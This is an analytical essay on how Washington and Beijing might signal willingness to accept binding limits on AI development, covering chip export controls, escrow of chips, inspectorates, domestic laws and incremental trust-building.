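The chip rule of 16 November was the clearest unfriendly signal of the autumn. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Since companies train the most advanced models on many thousands of chips, the rule leaves Chinese companies enough computing power for modest projects but not for the largest ones. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

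The same rule removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. Chinese companies gained little in practice from this apparent concession, because the government had never enforced the regulations it was withdrawing.

The US government has let Nvidia sell the H200, which is older and less powerful than its best chip, to China under license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ. On 20 November, Trump said he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would not mind selling none. He added that China would make its own if it could not buy them.

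Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS, part of the Commerce Department, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent's department therefore helped write the rule while he was negotiating the incident channel, so a fight between these departments does not easily explain the mixed signals. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in one interview, Bessent both described the understanding on military AI and said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips.

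The combination makes sense if Washington wants to cooperate on accidents and compete on everything else. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, similarly concluded in Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's conduct fits this interpretation well. The interpretation also suggests that Beijing should not treat progress on the incident channel as a first step toward a cap on training runs.

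Trump's remarks are harder to interpret. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By November he was promising guardrails, but Frudd reported that he told Fox News he would oppose regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition is more informative than his general support for "moderate" rules. Investors value AI companies partly for the models they expect them to build, so Trump could oppose many serious limits on those grounds.

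The president also had domestic reasons to sound more cautious. KJZZ reports that he announced the guardrails amid growing technology outages and after midterm elections in which voters from both parties showed opposition to unrestrained data center construction. He might therefore have made the same announcement even if he would never sign a binding agreement with China.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary document that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company would face no legal penalty for missing a deadline.

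By CSET's reasoning, the accord should be more credible because public and private leaders endorsed it together. But both may have wanted to avoid stricter laws, and an administration hostile to regulation would have had good reason to prefer an accord. The accord is therefore weak evidence of willingness to be bound. The auditors could matter later because the United States would have people experienced in checking its laboratories. They would reassure Beijing more if they published their findings.

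Other Americans sent stronger messages. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Neither speaks for the administration. A Chinese analyst who treated every prominent American as a spokesman for Washington would misjudge its willingness to reach an agreement, overestimating it from these statements and underestimating it from the chip rule.

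### Embraces and threats from Beijing

Beijing's signals that week were just as mixed. Xi hugged Trump at the airport, the first time as president that he had gone there to greet a foreign leader, according to 張. Meanwhile, China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures over the chip rule. Xi himself made no public threat, the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported, drawing on the Financial Times.

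The leadership may have divided the work, letting the ministry threaten while Xi protected his relationship with Trump. Or the ministry may have just been doing its job. In either case, Xi had a strong motive to be warm toward Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls, and that divisions within the Trump administration gave China a reason to stay close to Trump.

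The welcome was unusual, so it showed that Xi valued the relationship. Some Chinese nationalists may have disliked seeing him honor Trump days after new American restrictions. But Xi would also have gone to the airport if his government had wanted only chips, so the hug is almost no evidence of whether China would accept limits on AI.

China's mineral controls are more serious, because American chip and weapons makers need the materials. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Beijing had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, and it is unclear whether Beijing extended it.

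An extension would be friendly but ambiguous. New mineral controls could wreck the trade truce and strengthen the officials in Washington who want a harder line, so Beijing has selfish reasons to hold back. It also has milder options, such as penalizing particular American technology companies or requiring more licenses for minerals with defense uses. Washington would learn from these choices how far Beijing will go to resist chip controls, but little about AI limits.

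Chinese demand for the H200 has been weak, even though China often complains about chip controls. Early in 2026, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the chips, probably to help domestic manufacturers. If so, Beijing accepted slower progress for some of its laboratories in return for independence from American suppliers. That would be a real sacrifice but not a signal of restraint, because the aim was still to develop AI.

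Companies may also have preferred to rent better chips abroad, which the November rule makes harder. American officials should therefore not conclude from the weak sales that Beijing no longer cares about chip controls, because it may care a great deal about access to new chips even if it cares little about being allowed to buy an old one.

### Refusal or leverage?

The timing of the chip controls does not show whether Washington is refusing all limits or building leverage for a deal. The Biden administration tightened controls a month before Woodside and again on 2 December 2024, just over two weeks after Lima (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*). The Trump administration tightened them again three days before Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology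 before meeting Xi.

The two readings do predict different behavior:

| What to look for | If Washington only wants to win | If it wants leverage for AI limits | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its best chips from China | Yes | Yes, until there is a deal | Yes |
| Suspends a control in a bargain | Only for something it badly needs | Yes | Yes, in 2025, in a deal that included minerals |
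| Says which AI commitment would bring relief | No | Yes | Not publicly |
| Offers to limit its own laboratories too | No | Yes, if China does the same | Not publicly |

The 2025 trade agreement is the best evidence that controls are negotiable. China suspended its new controls on rare earth metals for a year. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its technology controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Euro2day. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists that suspension among several American concessions. But a government that cared only about winning might have made the same trade, since its own industries needed the metals. Washington has yet to show that it would use controls as leverage for limits on AI, as it has for trade.

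The November rule leaves room for such a bargain. Officials will review license applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could approve more without rewriting the rule. Rented computing power also suits a bargain because it is easier to withdraw than chips. Washington could order a data center in Malaysia to stop serving a Chinese company that broke an agreement, but it can't easily take back a chip once Nvidia has delivered it to China.

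Strict controls could even help Washington send a credible signal later, because lifting them would mean giving up something valuable. Suppose the controls are worth 80 to a US government that only wants to win, since they protect its lead, and 40 to one that would accept a cap, since a lead matters less when both countries have to stop at the same point. If being believed is worth 60 to either government, only the second would offer to lift the controls.

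This opportunity may not last. If Chinese chips improved until the controls were worth only 50 to the first government, it could make the same offer and still gain. Beijing would then learn nothing from the offer and have less reason to want it. Trump's remark that China can make chips itself suggests that he understands part of this problem.

A domestic explanation fits the November rule at least as well as either reading. A scandal at Nvidia and reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling had put Lutnick under pressure to act. Even a US government willing to accept limits on AI might have issued the rule to calm Congress. If 60 percent of willing governments and 80 percent of unwilling ones would have issued it under that pressure, an official in Beijing who initially put the chance of American willingness at 30 percent should lower it to about 24 percent. That drop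 would not be a reason to give up on talks.

Beijing may face the same difficulty after the new Congress meets in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were preparing to press for stricter chip controls. The party also includes some of the most outspoken American advocates of restraining AI laboratories. A future US government could therefore be more willing than Trump's to limit its own companies and also more determined to keep chips from China.

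## Acts that would show willingness to accept binding limits

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines whether the United States, if it were certain to gain a decisive lead in AI, could convince China that it would not use the lead to threaten China's survival. They wrote about this problem because a rival that expected such a threat might start a war to stop the lead from emerging. The paper does not cover limits on building AI. But a government that plans to cheat on such a limit is also seeking a decisive lead, so most of their reasoning also applies to an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

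A cost that looks large today may look small beside the gains from a decisive lead. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The threat of losing $100 billion would restrain many governments now, but it might not restrain a government after AI had made its economy several times larger.

A restrained government also may not stay restrained, which they call the type shift problem. A rival may even expect a government to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach, since no official has ever held that much power. In their model, the rival tolerates this risk only up to a point. Suppose a war would cost China 20 and an American government that abused its lead would cost it 200. China will then wait only if it sees no more than a 10 percent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. (These figures are invented, like those in the examples below.)

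### Why a higher price does not help

In the model, the American government is either restrained, and gains nothing by using its lead against China, or aggressive, and gains, say, 100. China can attack before the lead emerges, which would leave each country 20 worse off, and will attack unless the United States sends a convincing signal.

Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, such as a huge payment into an international fund. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and then collect its 100. It would therefore match any payment that a restrained government was willing to make. A payment above 120 would deter the aggressive government, but the restrained one would refuse to pay more than 20.

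An installment cost fails for the same reason. Both governments owe the payments whatever they do with the lead, so the payments do not make using it less attractive.

Tying hands could work in principle. If breaking the promise carried a penalty of more than 100, even an aggressive government would not use its lead, so China would be safe with either type. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president whose broken promise had benefited the country. Other governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, and a country with a decisive lead may not need them. Some deterrent would remain, since a country might prefer to outgrow its rivals peacefully rather than rule them by force, but Patell and Guest think it is probably too weak to make the promise credible.

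### Escrow and foreclosure guarantees

Reducible costs are more promising. Patell and Guest's main example is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. The deposit must still be worth more than the owner would gain by cheating. But an owner that cheats loses it automatically, even if voters are not angry and other countries no longer have influence.

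If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for that date and then break its promise. The right amount is hard to set because a sum that is politically possible today may be trivial to a country that AI has made rich. A country with a decisive lead might also take its deposit back by force. The third party could reduce that risk by destroying the deposit at the first sign of a breach, so the country would have to attack its rival and the third party at the same time.

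A foreclosure guarantee would make the forbidden act difficult or impossible instead of expensive. For example, a government might use only AI systems that cannot design new weapons, or that refuse to do so even when the president asks. It might build weapons that stop working once they enter another country's airspace. The equivalent for a cap on training would be chips that cannot be used in a training run above the agreed size. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that comparable hardware could take several more years to develop.

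If such a guarantee worked and the rival could confirm it, the rival would not need to know the government's type. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to confirm that every system it knew about obeyed the restriction and that no secret system existed. A system that obeyed it could still help with ordinary science that later led to weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction.

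### What uncertainty changes

Patell and Guest treat a guaranteed American lead as the hardest case. A real Chinese government would be unsure whether a decisive lead was possible, whether the United States would gain one, and whether it would use that lead against China. If Beijing gave each a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones held, the chance of disaster would be 12.5 percent, slightly above the 10 percent it could tolerate. An American signal that lowered only the last estimate, from 50 percent to 35, would reduce the total to about 9 percent. The signal would not have to prove that Washington was restrained, or last forever if Beijing expected to catch up within a few years.

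Uncertainty also helps a cap on training. A government that promises not to use its lead is tempted to break the promise when it already has the lead, but one that promises not to exceed a cap would have to cheat before knowing whether it will get the lead. If a decisive lead is worth 1,000 and a secret training run has a 5 percent chance of producing it, the run has an expected value of 50. A penalty of 60 would deter it, provided that the rival was sure to catch the breach. If the chance rose to 20 percent, the run would be worth 200 and the penalty would have to be larger, so an agreement that was strong enough when the two governments signed it might later fail.

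### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about anything that either government might do:

- What would an unwilling state lose by it?
- Can the rival observe it?
- How hard is it to reverse?
- Would it survive a change of leader?
- Does another motive explain it?

Sunk costs do not show willingness to accept limits, so the test of an act is what an unwilling state would lose by it. The rival must also be able to observe the act, because nobody can punish a breach they cannot see.

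The power shift problem makes reversibility important, since an unwilling government could behave well until it was ahead and then stop. Few acts are completely irreversible, but some take a long time to undo. If leaving an agreement takes a year and the rival can see it happening, the rival has a year to respond.

An act that is hard for one leader to reverse can be easy for the next. A president might be embarrassed to abandon an agreement he signed, while his successor might have promised voters to abandon it. Chinese analysts have reason to watch for such changes. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the two countries' fragile détente. After the Republicans' setbacks in the midterm elections, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's basic approach to China had not changed. But the uncertainty from a change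 of leader or domestic unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

The last test matters because another motive for an act brings its likelihood ratio closer to 1. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims governments have in arms control negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. Governments have often pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so a selfish motive does not rule out a sincere one.

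### Seven acts compared

The table applies the tests to seven actions either government could take. The ratings are judgments, and a well-informed official might reasonably move several up or down a step.

| Act | What would an unwilling state lose? | Can the rival observe it? | Is it hard to reverse? | Would it survive a new leader? | Does another motive explain it? | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
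| Report its own serious AI incident through the bilateral channel | Little, unless the incident would have stayed secret | Yes | Yes, but it promises nothing more | No, it binds nobody | Largely: avoiding retaliation | Weak |
| Visibly halt a large training run | Some, and more each month | Partly | No | No | Often: expense or technical trouble | Weak |
| Agree to a written human-control rule that defines a breach | Some, if the rule bans useful weapons | The text, but hardly compliance | Not very | Perhaps | Partly: avoiding accidental war | Weak to moderate |
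| Hold a reciprocal trial inspection of a data center | Some, depending on who picks the site | Yes | No | No, though it sets a precedent | Partly: learning about the rival | Moderate |
| Pass a law with penalties that binds its own leading developers | A lot, if the law covers government projects too | The text and some enforcement | Fairly in the US, less in China | Probably in the US, unclear in China | Partly: controlling companies for domestic reasons | Moderate to strong |
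| Put valuable resources in escrow | A lot, if the deposit is large enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the third party stands firm | Hardly | Strong, but hard to arrange |
| Fund and admit a permanent inspectorate | A lot | Yes | Fairly | More likely than most | Hardly | Strong |

An incident report is weak evidence that a government would accept binding limits, because a government has selfish reasons to admit an accident that its rival would discover anyway. The strength of the evidence depends on what the government reports. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished between accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, according to VOA. Disclosing a near miss in one of its own laboratories would mean giving up a secret, while reporting an attack by criminals might only be a request for help.

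A halt to a training run is hard to interpret from outside. A satellite might detect that a data center was using less power, but the run might have finished or failed. The halt would be more informative if the government named the run beforehand, stated the conditions for resuming it, and let outsiders check that the chips were not running something else.

The value of a human-control rule depends on what it forbids. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries. A rule that required an officer to review the evidence for each strike would reduce that advantage, but the vague understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen might not.

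### A permanent inspectorate

Whether a government lets inspectors in, and where it lets them go, would reveal much more about its willingness to accept binding limits than whether it pays for them. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) treats the budget for inspections as negligible compared with the costs of building weapons and fighting wars.

To check a cap on training runs, inspectors would need to confirm that known data centers obeyed it and that no secret ones existed. At a declared site, they could count the chips and compare electricity use with records of the chips' activity. These checks would not catch a government that obeyed the cap at its declared sites and trained its largest model somewhere else. The right to visit undeclared sites at short notice would therefore be the most revealing part of the agreement, because a government with something to hide would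 object to it most.

A government unwilling to accept binding limits, but with no secret site yet, might let inspectors in and expel them later. Its rival would see the expulsion. If an illegal training run then took six months, the rival would have most of that time to restart its own research or cut off chip supplies. If a decisive run took only two weeks, the rival would have much less time to respond.

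An inspectorate would also be more likely than most measures to outlast a leader. It would have staff, a budget and probably a treaty behind it, so a new president would have to act to remove it, and Beijing would notice. An equivalent inspectorate in China would let Washington learn whether laboratories were obeying the limits without relying on Chinese courts or officials, which a Chinese law alone could not do.

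### Chips in escrow

Patell and Guest suggest using computing power as a deposit to back a promise. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Nobody would have to decide when to return the deposit, because the United States could use the chips throughout. A government willing to accept binding limits would lose little under this arrangement, but one that broke its promise to join a race would lose chips it wanted for that race.

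If both countries did this, their deposits might be very unequal sacrifices. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, AsiaOne reported. If he is right, giving up a thousand advanced chips would hurt Beijing more than Washington, and the two would need to agree on shares of their computing power instead of numbers of chips. The shares would have to be large, because a government with only 5 percent of its chips abroad could give them up and race with the other 95 percent. Each country would also have to keep replacing old chips with new ones, or its deposit would become worthless.

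The host would need to be a country that both governments trusted and neither could coerce. Beijing in particular might worry about losing its deposit over an unrelated dispute. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Chinese officials could easily imagine the same happening to their deposit in a crisis over Taiwan. An agreement could list the breaches for which a country would lose its deposit, but the host would still have to resist pressure to take it for other reasons.

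Patell and Guest say that such mechanisms are far outside normal security policy and that the United States is very unlikely to accept one today. Escrow's high rating therefore reflects what either government could learn if the other agreed to it. A refusal would be almost no evidence that a government is unwilling to accept binding limits, since nearly every willing government would refuse too.

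### A law that binds the leading developers

A law is easier to arrange, because a government can pass one without its rival's consent. Suppose Congress banned unlicensed training runs above a certain size, required companies to report the computing power they used, and set fines larger than anything the companies could hope to gain by cheating. The law would slow American companies, so an American government that meant to win the race would have good reason to oppose it.

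It would be quite surprising if Trump signed such a law, because before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If Congress overrode his veto, the law would bind him without making Beijing any more confident about him.

Beijing should look for exemptions in any US law that limits AI. A law that covered companies but left out the armed forces and intelligence agencies would let a government unwilling to accept limits move its most important work into secret programs. The Pentagon keeps some programs so secret that it tells only a few senior members and staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees about certain details. Patell and Guest suggest barring this level of secrecy for weapons developed with AI, so that more people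 in Congress would know about them. They also warn that the change could backfire, because a rival might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

A law could also include a penalty that would take effect without action by a later president. Patell and Guest point to the nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned a set period after a complaint of serious noncompliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. In an AI agreement, chip controls could return in the same way after a Chinese breach, and China could have an automatic response to an American one. But a false accusation could end the whole agreement.

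The most informative Chinese law would probably be one that ended the exemption in China's generative AI rules for models that developers keep from the public. If Beijing extended the rules to the largest private training runs and then publicly penalized a leading company such as Alibaba for breaking them, the party's interest in censorship could not explain these actions. American officials would still not know what military laboratories were doing, so a Chinese law needs inspectors behind it more than an American one does.

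### Why a willing government may refuse

A government can be willing to respect a limit but unwilling to let its rival check that it does. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch a breach, but inspectors also learn things that could help their own country in a war or an arms race. Sometimes any monitoring thorough enough for one side would be unsafe for the other.

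| What inspectors may do | Chance of catching a breach | Harm to the host from exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the rival relies on satellites and spies | 20% | 0 |
| Count chips and read power meters | 50% | 10 |
| Read training records | 85% | 40 |
| Examine code and question staff | 95% | 80 |

Suppose, in this invented example, that the visiting country wants to catch at least 80 percent of breaches and the host will accept no more than 30 units of harm. None of the four arrangements meets both conditions, so the two countries keep racing even if both would have honored the agreement. A sealed device that reported only how much computing a site had done might catch 80 percent of breaches and do 15 units of harm. Better technology could make an agreement possible even if neither government's intentions had changed.

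In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq under Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. They conclude that Iraq had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. The outside world never became confident that the weapons programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. An American official who treats a Chinese refusal to admit inspectors as proof of cheating could make the same mistake.

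Democracies have been just as reluctant. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. This approach works poorly for AI because so much of what matters happens inside buildings.

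*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) points out that states may want to restrain a military technology without losing its civilian uses. An American government that sincerely wanted a cap might still refuse a version that would delay medical research.

A willing government may also fear looking weak. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension, going back to the economist Thomas Schelling, between sharing the benefits of cooperation and getting the best terms for oneself. The government that offers inspections first may appear to need the agreement more, and its rival may hold out for a better offer. Patell and Guest worry that if Washington could reliably bind itself, adversaries could press it to make unreasonable commitments. They still think restraint can be in America's interest. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed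 its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than to win one.

Among skeptics in Washington, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues instead that the United States tends to keep respecting agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the process. If so, a government that cheated could expect years of American restraint, and the penalty for breaking an agreement would be smaller than it looked on paper. The INF Treaty partly supports this argument, since Washington publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. But it did leave, and an agreement with automatic penalties would depend less on how soon Washington chose to act.

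Some officials may see no point in making an offer. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, later said China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. A government may not accept a limit while it still hopes to win the race, even if it would accept one when the race was clearly lost or tied.

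### Starting with small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around this kind of mistrust. One side would announce a series of small concessions, carry them out on schedule, and invite the other side to respond. It would continue for a while even without a response, but never concede enough to endanger itself. If the other side reciprocated, the concessions could become larger.

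Something like this happened the following year, when President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. By August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The announcement was not the only cause, since the governments had been negotiating for years and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. The treaty did not cover underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections, so small steps had not removed the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe.

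Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, gave the idea a firmer basis. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain a two-round version of his model, in which the states deal with each other first over something small and then over something larger. Benign states in the model prefer mutual cooperation, while hostile ones would rather cheat a partner that cooperates.

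Suppose the larger matter is a cap on training. A benign government would gain 20 if both sides kept to it, and a hostile government would gain 20 by cheating a partner that trusted it. Each side thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is benign. A hostile government could behave well in the first round to cheat in the second, but it would gain from this only if its partner was benign, so its average gain from pretending would be 6. It will not pretend if it would lose more than 6 by behaving well in the first round. With the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes' version, a benign government would risk up to 15 in that round. Only a benign government would therefore take a first step with between 6 and 15 at stake.

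The first step can be too small as well as too large. If only 2 were at stake, a hostile government would cooperate and wait. This is one reason to expect little from exchanges of views or routine incident reports. When trust is lower, the first step should be smaller, but it is also easier to get wrong. If the chance that the other side is benign is 10 percent, the stake has to lie between 2 and 2.5.

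Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. Steps of intermediate size worked best, as the model predicted, but the effect was much smaller than it predicted. Even in the best conditions, players remained quite unsure about each other, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also did more harm than the model predicts. The players knew they were in an experiment and had much less to lose than Washington and Beijing, so real officials might be even more cautious.

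Rewarding every step has a drawback too. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a conflict between long-term trust and short-term cooperation. If Washington relaxed a chip control each time Beijing did something helpful, it would get more cooperation but learn less from it about whether to trust Beijing.

The approach works only if a government can survive a betrayal. If the first step were a joint halt to the largest training runs, a government that secretly continued might gain a decisive lead. If a benign government would lose 200 points instead of a few by being cheated, it would have to be almost 90 percent sure of its partner before taking even a modest first step. If it were 30 percent sure, it would refuse, and so would a benign partner.

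A large gain from cheating in the second round can stop the first step from separating hostile governments from benign ones, even if that step is safe. If a hostile government could gain 100 by cheating on the cap, pretending to be benign would be worth 30 on average. It would have to lose more than 30 on the first step to be exposed, but a benign government would still risk no more than 15, so no first step would separate the two. This is the power shift problem again, and it suggests that early steps should make later cheating less profitable. If inspectors would catch four out of five breaches before the government gained from them, cheating on the cap would be worth 20 on average and pretending would be worth 6, so a first step of between 6 and 15 could work.

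A reciprocal trial inspection would show willingness to accept binding limits better than a halt would. There is a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking an unratified treaty. The two governments then agreed on how to verify the treaty, and it entered into force in 1990. An AI trial could begin with one commercial data center in each country, where visitors would try to work out from power use and computing records whether the chips were training a large model. The trial would be more revealing if each host listed ten sites and let the visitors choose, because an unwilling government that picked the site itself could offer the one least likely to raise suspicion. A government that cheated might learn something about the other's equipment, but this would not win it the AI race.
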